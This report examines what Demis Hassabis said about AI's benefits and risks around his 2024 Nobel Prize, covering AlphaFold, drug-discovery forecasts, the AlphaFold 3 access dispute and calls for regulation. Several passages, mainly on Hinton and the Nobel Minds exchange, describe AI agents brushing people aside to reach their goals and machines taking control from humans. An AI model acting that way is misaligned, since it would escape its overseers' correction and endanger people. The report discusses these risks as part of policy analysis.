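# What Demis Hassabis said about the benefits and risks of AI around his 2024 Nobel Prize

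## The 2024 chemistry prize and the record of what Hassabis said

Demis Hassabis, a British computer scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Between the announcement of the prize on 9 October 2024 and the end of the Nobel events in Stockholm in mid-December, he spoke in public at least twelve times and put his name to an essay. He discussed what AI could do for science and medicine, and the dangers of systems more capable than those of 2024. The prize gave him a larger audience than usual, and people had reason to listen because few others had a job with as much say over how companies build such systems.

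Hassabis came to AI through games. *AI in wrong hands could be ‘used for harm’* (Marshall, 2024), a Press Association report from the day of the announcement, describes him as a child chess prodigy who designed a best-selling video game, Theme Park, in his teens, then studied at Cambridge and earned a doctorate at University College London. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and his biography for the *Nobel Prize Dialogue* says the company is now "central to Google's AI efforts". Other Google teams were moving under DeepMind in October 2024, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*, which left Hassabis in charge of all of Google's AI work. He also ran Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company he founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. He spoke that autumn both as a scientist and as the head of two businesses with a stake in how the public sees AI.

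Hassabis's stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In their November 2024 essay *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*, Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for research, technology and society, described building AGI responsibly as DeepMind's founding mission. The slides for Hassabis's Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), describe DeepMind as "founded in 2010 as a research lab to build AGI". He called AGI his "overarching dream" at a news conference in Stockholm, as shown in AP Archive's clip *Demis Hassabis explains what can be expected next* (2024).

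### The prize and how the Academy divided it

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded half of the 2024 chemistry prize to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design". Hassabis and his DeepMind colleague John Jumper shared the other half "for protein structure prediction" (official page, *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024*). Hassabis's quarter of the 11 million Swedish kronor prize was 2.75 million kronor (about £200,000).

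Half of the prize went to Hassabis and Jumper for predicting the shapes of existing proteins from their sequences, and the other half went to Baker for designing new proteins not found in nature. Reporters sometimes confused the two. Nawaz and Merchant's *Winner of Nobel Prize in chemistry*, an interview for the American television programme PBS NewsHour, credited all three laureates with AlphaFold, and in it Amna Nawaz told Hassabis that he and Jumper had found ways to design proteins as well as decode them.

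The prize honours one narrow system, AlphaFold2, which Hassabis and Jumper presented in 2020. It therefore adds more credibility to what he says about AI in biology than to his forecasts about AGI, which nobody had built and which the Academy was not judging.

The 2024 physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on artificial neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. Hinton had left Google in 2023 and was warning that machines might one day take control from people. Interviewers repeatedly asked Hassabis about these warnings, so some of what he said about risk that autumn was a reply to Hinton's views rather than something he brought up himself.

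### AGI, misuse and loss of control

Hassabis and Manyika define AGI as "a system that can perform almost any cognitive task at a human level". AlphaFold can predict the shape of a protein in minutes but cannot draft a letter, whereas an AGI would be a single system that could, for example, learn tax law and then plan a chemistry experiment, both about as well as a capable person. Hassabis often says "human-level" for the same idea. Axios reporters explained AGI in their own words as "systems that can outsmart humans", which is a higher bar. Hassabis used a separate word, "super-intelligence", in that interview. A date or danger that he attaches to AGI therefore does not necessarily apply to machines far beyond human ability.

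Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system; Hassabis calls such people "bad actors". Loss of control is harm from a system acting in ways its makers and users cannot correct or stop. Hinton gave examples of both at *Nobel Minds*, a televised round table of laureates (machine-transcribed by the note-taking service Coconote). One of his examples of misuse was using AI to create dangerous pathogens. For loss of control, he described AI agents that pursue goals people gave them and conclude that they can reach those goals better if they brush people aside. This can happen without anyone intending harm. The two risks also need different remedies, since keeping a model away from criminals does not help its makers stop it if they lose control.

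### The occasions

In October he spoke mostly to the general press. The Nobel Prize's website interviewed him just after the call from Stockholm, and the transcript is on its official page *Demis Hassabis Interview* (2024). Newspaper interviews followed, including one by Madhumita Murgia printed in The Straits Times, *'It feels like a watershed moment for AI'* (2024).

In November, Hassabis spoke to more specialised audiences. He addressed the drug industry at a Financial Times summit, which the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology covered. His employer, Google DeepMind, then hosted the AI for Science Forum with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Google's *The AI for Science Forum* (2024) describes the audience as the scientific community, policymakers and industry leaders, and an attendee recalled in Digital Science's *Deep Minds* (2024) that guests came by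 invitation. The Economist also interviewed him and Manyika together for *AI for science*, an episode of its podcast Babbage.

December brought the formal events of Nobel Week, whose dates appear in the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel week in Sweden*.

| Date (2024) | Occasion | Audience | What survives | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | Telephone interview after the Nobel call | Readers of the Nobel Prize website | Full transcript in *Demis Hassabis Interview* | High, but short and unprepared |
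| 9 October | News conference, London | Reporters | Press Association report by Marshall | Good inside quotation marks; the rest is paraphrase |
| 10 October | PBS NewsHour | American television viewers | Full transcript from Nawaz and Merchant | Good, with small errors |
| 21 October | Axios interview by video link | American news readers | Selected quotations in Axios | Fair; no transcript |
| 24 October (printed) | Interview with Madhumita Murgia | Newspaper readers | Article by Murgia | A journalist's edit |
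| 6 November | Financial Times Pharma and Biotech Summit, London | Drug industry | Report in Pharmaceutical Technology | Fair; some quotations are garbled |
| 18 November | AI for Science Forum, London | Invited scientists, officials and executives | Recorded conversation with Hannah Fry | High for his words; his own company published it |
| 18 November | Essay in Fortune | Business readers | Full text by Hassabis and Manyika | High, but two people signed it |
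| November | Babbage podcast | Listeners of The Economist | Audio | High if taken from the audio |
| 6 December | Recorded Nobel interview, Stockholm | Visitors to the Nobel Prize website | Video, with a timed list of questions | High |
| 7 December | News conference, Stockholm | Reporters | Agency reports; five-minute clip from AP Archive | Mixed |
| 8 December | Nobel lecture, Stockholm | Public in the hall and on a webcast | Slides and a 29-minute video | High for the video; slides alone are not speech |
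| 9 December | *Nobel Minds*, Stockholm | Students, family and friends; television viewers | Broadcast; machine transcript by Coconote | High for the broadcast, low for the transcript |

### How far each kind of record can be trusted

Texts that Hassabis signed are the safest evidence of what he wanted to say, though the Fortune essay has two authors and its "we" sometimes means Google. The Fortune essay is also easy to confuse with another that DeepMind published that month, *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). Hassabis is not among that essay's five authors, but its title phrase also occurs in the last paragraph of the Fortune essay.

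Some of his spoken remarks were also prepared text. In his written statement in Google DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis & John Jumper awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (2024), he said he hoped people would look back on AlphaFold as a "first proof point" of what AI can do for science, and Marshall quoted nearly the same sentence from that day's news conference. "Watershed moment" appears in both the Axios interview and Murgia's headline. Such repetition is good evidence that a line mattered to him, but it doesn't amount to several independent statements of a considered view.

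News reports pose the larger problem, because reporters choose what to include. The Stockholm news conference of 7 December is the clearest case. In the five answers in the AP Archive clip, Hassabis discusses proteins, drug discovery, the origins of DeepMind and his hopes for AGI, and regulation does not come up. The report by the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), which the Philippine broadcaster GMA carried as *Nobel laureates urge strong AI regulation*, is almost entirely about regulation. Relying on either one would give a reader a lopsided idea of what he emphasised that day.

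Even direct quotations from that event vary. AFP quotes Hassabis as recommending "fast and nimble regulations", while The Brussels Times' *Nobel laureates say AI needs to be 'properly' regulated* (2024) has "quick and flexible". Most likely, someone translated his words into another language and back. The Brussels Times also ends another quotation with a clause about preventing harmful misuse that is missing from the AFP text. Either AFP cut the clause or an editor added it, and only a full recording could show which. In the AFP report's passage about Elon Musk, "he" could mean either Hassabis or Hinton.

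Paraphrasing and editing also make the record less reliable, in ways that are harder to notice. Marshall quotes only the words "human level" in his sentence on whether AI might become dangerous, so the rest can't be treated as Hassabis's wording. Axios joined parts of his answers with ellipses and once added the word "intelligence" in square brackets. Pharmaceutical Technology quoted him as wanting AI "to help celebrate finding cures", where he almost certainly said "accelerate".

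The published file of the Nobel lecture contains 27 slides without the spoken text. One slide has the heading "Advancing AI responsibly" and four short statements. The file doesn't show how long Hassabis spent on that slide, but the video does. Isomorphic Labs' *Nobel Prize lecture* (2025) gives the venue as the Aula Magna of Stockholm University. The programme in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Lectures 2024* (2024) places Hassabis's lecture between Baker's and Jumper's.

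Machine-made transcripts need the most care. The PBS transcript is mostly accurate, but it carries a notice about possible errors and is missing a word where Hassabis talks about "how own brains work". The Coconote transcript of *Nobel Minds* is much worse. Hassabis appears as "Dennis", speakers are not labelled, and the presenter's questions often run into the previous guest's answers. A name or a reply usually shows who is talking, but when a student asks how AI could serve democracy, the first laureate to answer is not named, and only the content suggests it is Hassabis. Anyone quoting that answer should check it against the programme, which the BBC showed in two 26-minute parts on 14 and 21 December. The discussion of AI is in the first part, according to the listing for BBC News' *Nobel Minds* (2024).

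The setting also affected how much Hassabis said about risk. The official page for the 6 December interview lists 26 questions over about 23 minutes, most of them about his life, his career and how research works. He spent just over a minute on his biggest concerns about AI and about a minute and a half on its greatest possibilities. The interviewer strongly influenced those proportions, so minutes or sentences are a poor measure of how much the risks worried Hassabis.

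Later accounts can differ from what Hassabis said at the time. On the day of the prize, he said that the Academy had reached him "only a few minutes before they announced it". Five months later he spoke to TIME magazine, and Perrigo (2025), in *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame*, put the gap at 20 minutes. That difference is unimportant, but a similar discrepancy in accounts of his forecasts and warnings would matter more. His later interviews return to the same subjects in new words, and it is easy to mistake his wording from 2025 or 2026 for what he said in Stockholm.

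## The benefits he promised, with AlphaFold as the evidence

Most of the benefits Hassabis promised in the Nobel period rest on a single argument, which he set out most fully in his Nobel lecture. AlphaFold solved a problem that biologists had worked on for 50 years. It used a general method, in which a computer learns a model of a huge space of possibilities and then uses the model to guide a search towards a measurable goal. He argued that many scientific problems have this form, so AI should be able to speed up much of science. AGI would help most, and on one of his last slides he called it "the ultimate general-purpose tool to help us understand the universe".

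The evidence for AlphaFold itself is very good, and the claim about other problems holds for some of them, but extending Hassabis's argument to AGI requires other evidence.

### How AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. In the AP Archive clip from Stockholm, Hassabis compares a protein to a string of beads that scrunches up into a ball. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids fairly easily, but finding one protein's shape by experiment can take years.

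A computer can't try every shape either, because a typical protein could in principle take about 10^300 of them, and checking them all would take longer than the age of the universe. Yet real proteins fold within milliseconds. Hassabis concluded that something in the physics must steer a protein towards its final shape, which meant a neural network might be able to learn the pattern from examples.

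The team trained AlphaFold2 on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over decades and stored in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. They also built knowledge of evolution and physics into its design. Evolution helps because positions in a protein chain that tend to change together across related species often touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold2 produces a draft structure, then refines it over several rounds by feeding it back into the network.

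Experimenters needed predictions with an average error below one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. AlphaFold2 reached that level in 2020 at CASP, a competition for prediction systems held every two years since 1994, and the organisers declared the problem solved. DeepMind then predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. By the time of the lecture, over 2 million researchers in 190 countries had used AlphaFold. Hassabis put the number above 3 million in *AI and science with Demis Hassabis* (2026), a public discussion at the Royal Society.

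Those figures measure how much AlphaFold is used, not how much faster biology has moved. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024) put the equivalent experimental work at hundreds of millions of researcher-years, but that estimate counts every prediction as an experiment saved, and nobody would have run most of those experiments. "Solved" also has a narrow meaning here, since Hassabis told reporters in Stockholm that AlphaFold2 had essentially solved the "static picture" of a single protein. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* explains that proteins in a cell vibrate and move among water and ions, all of which static models leave out. Users' accounts are better evidence of the benefits. Paul Nurse, a Nobel-winning biologist, said at the Royal Society event that AlphaFold lets his laboratory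 test hypotheses quickly, though he also advises Isomorphic Labs.

### Which problems the method fits

In the lecture, Hassabis traced the method back to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Go has about 10^170 possible positions. AlphaGo played against itself until it had a good model of which moves were promising, and then looked ahead only along those. This account describes AlphaGo better than AlphaFold2, which predicts a structure from the sequence and then corrects it, rather than comparing candidate shapes one after another. In both programs, though, a learned model lets the computer ignore nearly all the possibilities.

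Hassabis gave three conditions for a suitable problem: a massive space of combinations, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. He repeated them in Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a published conversation between the two men. The conditions are useful because they also rule problems out. Applied to six examples, they give roughly this result:

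| Problem | Space of possibilities | Objective | Data or simulator | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | About 10^170 positions | Win the game | Unlimited games of self-play | Good |
| Shape of one protein | About 10^300 shapes | Match the real structure | About 170,000 known structures | Good |
| Formal mathematical proof | Endless chains of steps | A proof that passes a computer check | Software that checks every step | Good |
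| Safe and effective drug | About 10^50 compounds | Several goals, some in conflict | Patchy; effects in people need trials | Partial |
| Simulating a whole cell | Vast | Many kinds of behaviour to match | Data in many incompatible forms | Poor so far |
| Setting interest rates | Small | People disagree about it | No way to rerun an economy | Poor |

Hassabis himself used the example of interest rates in a March 2026 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO* (2026). He hopes AI will eventually learn simulators good enough to make such questions tractable. He and Nurse have talked for 30 years about simulating a cell, and Nurse said in June 2026 that they hadn't got very far.

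Drug discovery matters most for his promises, but it only partly meets the conditions. A drug has to bind to its target, spare the rest of the body, survive the stomach and liver, and make the patient better. Chemists can't reduce all that to one score for a computer to maximise. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, whom the trade publication GEN quoted in June 2024, wrote that a structure "does not take you directly to a drug". Data are also scarce. Only about 2% of the public protein structures behind the newest models come paired with other molecules, according to Science News, and five drug companies are working together to train a model on their private data. Isomorphic is building about half a dozen further systems to predict toxicity and other properties. Hassabis acknowledged in Stockholm that structure is only one part of drug discovery, and he has cautioned that AI is no "magic bullet".

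In the lecture, Hassabis also made a bolder conjecture, that a learning algorithm on an ordinary, non-quantum computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. If he is right, the method will work on far more problems than it has solved so far. But his evidence comes from AlphaGo, AlphaFold and similar projects, and DeepMind picks problems that meet his conditions, so their success is weak evidence about the rest of nature.

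### From a narrow system to AGI

AlphaFold2 is weak evidence that anyone can build AGI, because people chose the problem, knew what a right answer looked like, already had the examples and designed the network around proteins. An AGI would have to do most of that for itself. Hassabis doesn't base his own expectations about AGI on AlphaFold either. He told Manyika that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, will form its backbone, and that a few more breakthroughs might still be needed.

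Those models have since supplied better evidence than AlphaFold could. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a year in which large language models solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. The same kind of model also writes software and answers everyday questions, so its success in mathematics is a sign of generality, unlike AlphaFold's success in biology.

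His nearer-term promises don't depend on AGI. He told Axios in October 2024 that "we don't have to wait", because existing AI could already transform drug discovery. In the same interview he called AI possibly "overhyped in the near term" and "still massively underrated in the long term". These judgements are hard to test, since disappointment now and success later would both confirm them.

### Drug discovery in months

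Hassabis made his most specific forecast at the Stockholm news conference. If Isomorphic's work succeeded, he hoped that within five to ten years the time needed to discover a drug would fall from an average of ten years to months, or even weeks. That window runs from the end of 2029 to the end of 2034, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

"Discover" can mean designing a drug or the whole process of getting one approved, which is commonly estimated to take ten years or more, including trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), citing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives several months for the first phase of trials, up to two years for the second and one to four years for the third. At the pass rates it lists, only about 6 or 7 in every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. Even if AI cut the design stage to months, patients would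 still wait years. Hassabis blurred the distinction between design and approval when he spoke of "a cure to a disease, in a matter of weeks". Better-designed drugs might also fail less often, which could matter more than speed, but only trials can show whether they do.

Isomorphic's progress is the best early check on the benefits he promised, and the company is behind schedule. At Davos in January 2025, Hassabis said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs "in clinical trials by the end of the year", and added, "That's the plan" (Gulf News' *DeepMind expects clinical trials for AI-designed drugs this year* (2025)). A year later he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). In May 2026 he told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" in the earlier forecast and had meant pre-clinical trials, which come before any tests in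 people, according to Quartz (2026). He may have misspoken, but nothing in the original remark suggests it. He also declined to give Fortune (2026) a date that month.

On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding and positive preclinical results. The revised date was about six weeks away, and Hassabis still spoke of driving its first programmes "towards clinical trials".

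Some rivals have moved faster than Isomorphic. Insilico, another AI drug company, already had candidates in trials in China in January 2026, Fortune (2026) noted. No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026, and the closest, zasocitinib, awaits a decision in early 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is debatable, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Isomorphic spent part of its first five years building tools, so its delay doesn't refute the forecast, but it has not yet taken any drug from idea to trial.

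### Energy and materials

Hassabis also predicted a breakthrough in energy or materials within a decade, or by about 2034. In his lecture slides, he cited work from 2022 on controlling the hot plasma in fusion reactors and from 2023 on discovering new materials. In the March 2026 interview, he still said AI would come to play a large role in these fields over the next few years. His forecast will be hard to judge unless he says what counts as a breakthrough. A new material that works in a laboratory might qualify, or perhaps only one that factories can make cheaply.

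### Who asks the questions

On the day of the prize, Hassabis said that the right question, hypothesis or conjecture would have to come from human scientists "at least for the next foreseeable future" (*Demis Hassabis Interview*), while AI would do "a lot of the legwork". In the 2026 conversation with Manyika, he gave the period as "the next decade or so". He also said that today's AI could not come up with a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how prime numbers are distributed, and that coming up with one would be much harder than solving a difficult problem.

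On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Hassabis's claim about posing conjectures still holds, since Bernhard Riemann posed the problem and AI helped to answer it 167 years later. But "legwork" now looks far too modest, as do the jobs he listed to Manyika for AI over the coming decade: number crunching, pattern matching and low-level coding.

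Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is impatient with the distinction between solving problems and posing them. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026), he accuses a fellow researcher of moving the goalposts by dismissing AI's creativity, within a week of the news, because it had never come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Hassabis can't fairly be accused of the same thing, because he made the distinction in 2024, before any of these proofs. But he sets a standard that almost no human scientist would meet. One test he proposes for AGI is to train a system only on knowledge from before 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

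Inventing a method falls between solving a problem and posing one, and AI did much worse at it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a test by the research group Epoch AI. Models had to find a training technique as good as one that people had recently invented and that the models had never seen. The human technique lets an AI teach itself from its previous mistakes. The models' best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

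Hassabis's conditions help explain the contrast with mathematics. Both tasks had a clear objective, but software can check a proof cheaply and with certainty, whereas testing each new training idea requires an expensive experiment. The Epoch result covers a single technique and may not hold for long. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported fast progress in the skills that AI research requires (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

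His 2024 statement was too broad in one respect. At the Royal Society in June 2026, the interviewer mentioned new papers in Nature, one of them from Google DeepMind, in which AI had made hypotheses and conducted experiments. Hassabis said there that current systems still can't choose the right problem. So AI can now suggest hypotheses within a question that people have set, but his prediction still holds for choosing which questions are worth asking. Yates (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, wants humans at the centre of that choice. This argument is about who should decide, so it would apply even if AI became good at choosing.

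### Weighing benefit against danger: the release of AlphaFold

With AlphaFold, Hassabis also had to decide whether a scientific tool was safe to share. Knowledge of protein shapes could in principle help someone design a toxin as well as a medicine. According to Hassabis's lecture slides, DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts in biosecurity and bioethics about AlphaFold "to ensure the benefits outweighed any risks". It published the code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, made the database of predictions free to everyone. The slide doesn't list the dangers the experts considered, so readers can't check their reasoning from it.

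DeepMind was less open with AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, including drugs. When it and Isomorphic published the system in Nature on 8 May 2024, they withheld the code. Scientists got a website instead, which didn't let them enter their own drug molecules and at first limited them to ten requests a day. More than 1,000 people signed a letter of protest, GEN reported, and one of its organisers complained that scientists could neither test nor reproduce the published claims. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University pointed out that researchers had learned a great deal by studying where AlphaFold2 fails, and couldn't do the same with AlphaFold 3.

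Isomorphic had a commercial reason to keep AlphaFold 3 from competitors, because it was already using the system to design drugs. Fear of misuse is a poor explanation for the decision to withhold the code. The companies had consulted more than 50 experts this time, and Jumper reportedly told the press that the benefits far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risks. Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, did name biosecurity among the factors the journal considers when authors withhold code.

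After the protest, executives at the two companies said they were working on a release for academics within six months, and they roughly met that deadline. DeepMind released the code and the trained model on 11 November 2024, a month after the prize announcement. A dated note on Google's post and a message sent that day to a University of California, San Francisco mailing list, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024), confirm the date. Access was still more restricted than for AlphaFold2. Applicants had to submit a form and wait two or three days for approval, and according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), the terms cover only non-commercial work by or for organizations such as universities and research institutes.

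AlphaFold's potential for misuse was relatively easy to assess because it does one kind of job. A few dozen specialists could consider most of the ways someone might abuse it, but no panel of that size could work through all the uses people might find for an AGI.

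## The risks he named and the rules he asked for

Around the time of his Nobel Prize, Hassabis spoke plainly about the misuse of AI and much more vaguely about the danger that developers might lose control of an advanced system. He wanted more research, more cooperation between governments, and regulation that could change quickly. He warned about misuse first, on the day of the prize.

### Misuse and the problem of access

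At the London news conference on 9 October, Hassabis called AI a "dual-purpose" technology. He said it could be among the most beneficial technologies humanity has had, but that "bad actors" could also use it for harm. Marshall quotes him as saying people would have to think very hard about how to "enable and empower" the good uses "whilst mitigating against the bad use cases and the risks".

Dual-purpose technologies are much older than computers. At *Nobel Minds*, another laureate brought up Fritz Haber, who won a Nobel Prize for the chemistry behind synthetic fertiliser and also made chemical weapons for the German army in the First World War. A government can ban gas shells and leave fertiliser on sale, but a general AI model is the same product for good and bad uses. A biologist studying how a virus enters a cell may type the same question as someone who wants to spread the virus, and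 the company running the model sees only the question.

So deciding who should have access is hard. Almost any restriction that stops a bad actor also hinders honest users, as the scientists who protested about AlphaFold 3's missing code pointed out. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse some requests and cut off customers who abuse it. If the company publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), anyone can copy and retrain the model, and the company can't take it back. Hinton called publishing the weights of large models "crazy" in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), because it makes misuse much easier. Hassabis's quoted remarks of 9 October describe the balance he wanted, but they don't cover who should get access to what.

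The phrase "bad actors" also suggests criminals and terrorists, but states may use AI to do harm too. Hinton told reporters in Stockholm that governments were unwilling to regulate themselves on lethal autonomous weapons, and he complained at *Nobel Minds* that the European rules on AI exempt military uses. None of Hassabis's quoted remarks from the London and Stockholm news conferences addresses limits on governments' own military use of AI.

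### Risk from the systems themselves

Hassabis also said on 9 October that present AI systems were not dangerous, but that this might change as they became more advanced and reached "human level" intelligence. Marshall mostly paraphrases this remark, then quotes Hassabis directly as saying that people needed to start research on these risks "in a really big way so that we are prepared for that".

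This could be a warning about loss of control, misuse, or both. A human-level system would be far more useful to a criminal than the chatbots of 2024, and Hassabis had talked about bad actors at the same news conference.

He was no more specific in his Nobel lecture. The slide headed "Advancing AI responsibly" includes the line "Technology as transformative as AGI requires exceptional care and foresight", and another is a call for AI to be built "responsibly and safely". Neither line mentions a specific risk. Two days earlier, an interviewer asked him about his biggest concerns. The official page, *Demis Hassabis Interview*, lists that question without his answer, so it doesn't show whether he mentioned loss of control.

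In an interview for the same series on the same day, Hinton was much more explicit. He warned of misuse and also of "these things taking over". He argued that people are building machines more intelligent than themselves, and that there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The only good example he could think of was a baby controlling its mother, which took a lot of evolution to bring about. He thought it crazy to be sure either that all would be well or that machines would take over. Since nobody knows, he wanted a lot of basic research on whether people can stay in control.

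Hassabis had also asked for large-scale research, so in practice the two men wanted something similar, but Hinton specified the question it should answer.

One passage in the AFP report of the 7 December news conference would change this picture if it were about Hassabis. In GMA's version, "he" told AFP about discussions with Elon Musk on the "existential threat" from inappropriate use of AI. "He" also indicated that Musk worried about AI taking control from humans, and was confident that Musk would pass this on to the incoming Trump administration.

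The preceding paragraphs are about Hassabis, so the grammar suggests that AFP meant him. Dawn (2024), a Pakistani newspaper, named him in a subheading, but its editors were working from the same AFP text and may have just read it that way. AFP may also have meant Hinton. He used the phrase "existential threat" himself that week, and Musk had once asked him to join an advisory board on AI safety, according to Fortune (2025). AFP also summarised loosely elsewhere in the report. It linked Hinton's regret about not thinking of safety earlier to the arms race, but the longer quotation in CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* shows that he was talking about superintelligence coming sooner than he had expected.

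No recording or differently worded version of the report has been found that shows who "he" was, so the passage is not evidence that Hassabis spoke of an existential threat in Stockholm. His later interviews are not evidence of that either, although he was clearer in them. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he distinguished between harm by bad actors and the risk from AGI itself, but that distinction dates from 2025.

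### The exchange at Nobel Minds

Hassabis came closest to discussing loss of control at *Nobel Minds* on 9 December, when the presenter pressed him. Several of his remarks there were answers to what someone else had just said, so the order of the conversation matters.

Hinton began by saying that OpenAI's AI model GPT-4 already knew much more than any one person. Asked whether he agreed, Hassabis said "I think so". Hinton then said that all the leading experts he knew, "people like Demis", believed machines would become smarter than people and disagreed only about how long it would take. Hassabis didn't dispute this when his turn came.

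The presenter asked Hinton whether machines would start bossing people around. Hinton replied that the real question was "Can you have things more intelligent than you and you still stay in control?", and he wanted a lot of research straight away on "how we remain the bosses". The presenter also asked Hassabis whether machines could outwit people to the point of ruling them.

Hassabis answered "No", but added "for now". He disagreed with Hinton about present systems, which he considered impressive but "still not that good", with weaknesses in planning, reasoning, imagination and creativity. But he said they would "get better rapidly", and that the outcome would depend on how people designed them and how society decided to deploy them.

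His reassurance about weak systems was always going to be temporary, and it mostly no longer applies. He was right that they would improve quickly, and after the mathematical proofs of 2026, the idea that AI is bad at reasoning offers little comfort.

The rest of his answer doesn't depend on the date, and here he and Hinton really do differ. Hassabis assumed that good design could keep people in charge and that the remaining problem was to choose it. Hinton was asking whether any such design exists for a system smarter than its designers. Hassabis gave no reason to think one does, though Hinton didn't prove otherwise. Hinton's point about the baby and its mother is weaker than it sounds, because engineers can at least try to build an intelligent servant, and evolution involved no such attempt.

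Other laureates were less worried about AI itself. One pointed out that people have always built things that outdo them, such as cars and planes, and accept this calmly. The presenter objected that planes still have human pilots. One of the two economists on the panel was more worried about the people controlling AI than about AI turning on humanity.

Then a laureate, who isn't named in Coconote's machine transcript, asked Hassabis who has an incentive to regulate AI. Everyone says it needs regulation, the laureate said, but politicians were playing catch-up and companies "just want to make money and get this stuff out there".

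Hassabis said that many people work on AI because of the good it could do in medicine and elsewhere. He accepted that there would be "a kind of coordination problem" and said that some form of international cooperation was needed. "I think we've got a few years to get our act together on that", he added. He said that leading researchers and laboratories should jointly demand this cooperation as AGI got closer and they learned more about what it might look like. He ended on human adaptability, saying that the chatbots of 2024 would have amazed AI researchers 25 years earlier, yet society had adapted to them almost seamlessly.

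Most of this doesn't answer the question. Hassabis named the people who should demand cooperation, but the companies among them are the ones the laureate suspected of wanting to rush products out. A company might still want rules that also bind its competitors, since it could then be careful without falling behind, but Hassabis didn't make that argument. His point about adaptability is weaker still, because people had adapted to systems he had just described as not very good, which is little evidence of how they would cope with an AGI.

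Hinton, speaking next, expected governments to find it very hard to cooperate against misuse, because all the big defence departments are developing autonomous weapons. He thought they would cooperate to prevent an AI takeover, since "we're all in the same boat". He said the Chinese Communist Party wants to be in control itself rather than have AI in control.

This gives governments a good reason to want the same outcome, but it doesn't mean they will act together. Every government can hope that nobody loses control of AI and still refuse to slow down first, in case a rival keeps going. Hassabis's phrase "coordination problem" describes that situation better than Hinton's boat does.

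### Two of the "few years"

Later in the programme, Hassabis mentioned the global summits on AI safety that Britain and South Korea had hosted, and the next one, in France. He wanted "a higher intensity and more rapid discussion" of the issues, including what new institutions the world needs and how to share the benefits widely.

The Paris summit in February 2025 did little to further his hopes, as the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing declaration. At the summit, two months after his more hopeful answer in Stockholm, Hassabis said that rules on AI work only if most countries agree to them, which seemed "very difficult for the world to do", according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He compared the problem with climate change.

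On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The proposal is close to what Hassabis asked for at *Nobel Minds*, and it deals with loss of control more directly than he did. But it is only a proposal, and Burnham's call shows how little governments had settled in the two years since Hassabis spoke. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so if the talks are delayed, domestic rules could be too.

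Hassabis never said how many years he meant by "a few". If he meant three to five, that period runs out between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029, and a compact agreed under Britain's presidency would come just in time. Countries that agreed on principles would still have to work out how to check that others were keeping to them. In December 2024, Hinton guessed there was a 50% chance of AI smarter than people within roughly four to 19 years. If it took only four, there would be hardly any time for a second round of talks.

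### "Fast and nimble" rules

At the Stockholm news conference two days before *Nobel Minds*, Hassabis called AI "a very important technology to regulate" and said the hard part was getting the rules right while the technology moved so fast. He recommended "fast and nimble regulations". According to the AFP report, he had been advising governments and civil society to build on existing rules in areas such as healthcare and transport, "see how the technology develops" and then adapt quickly. He thought the underlying issue was what people want to use AI for, and how to make sure all of humanity benefits.

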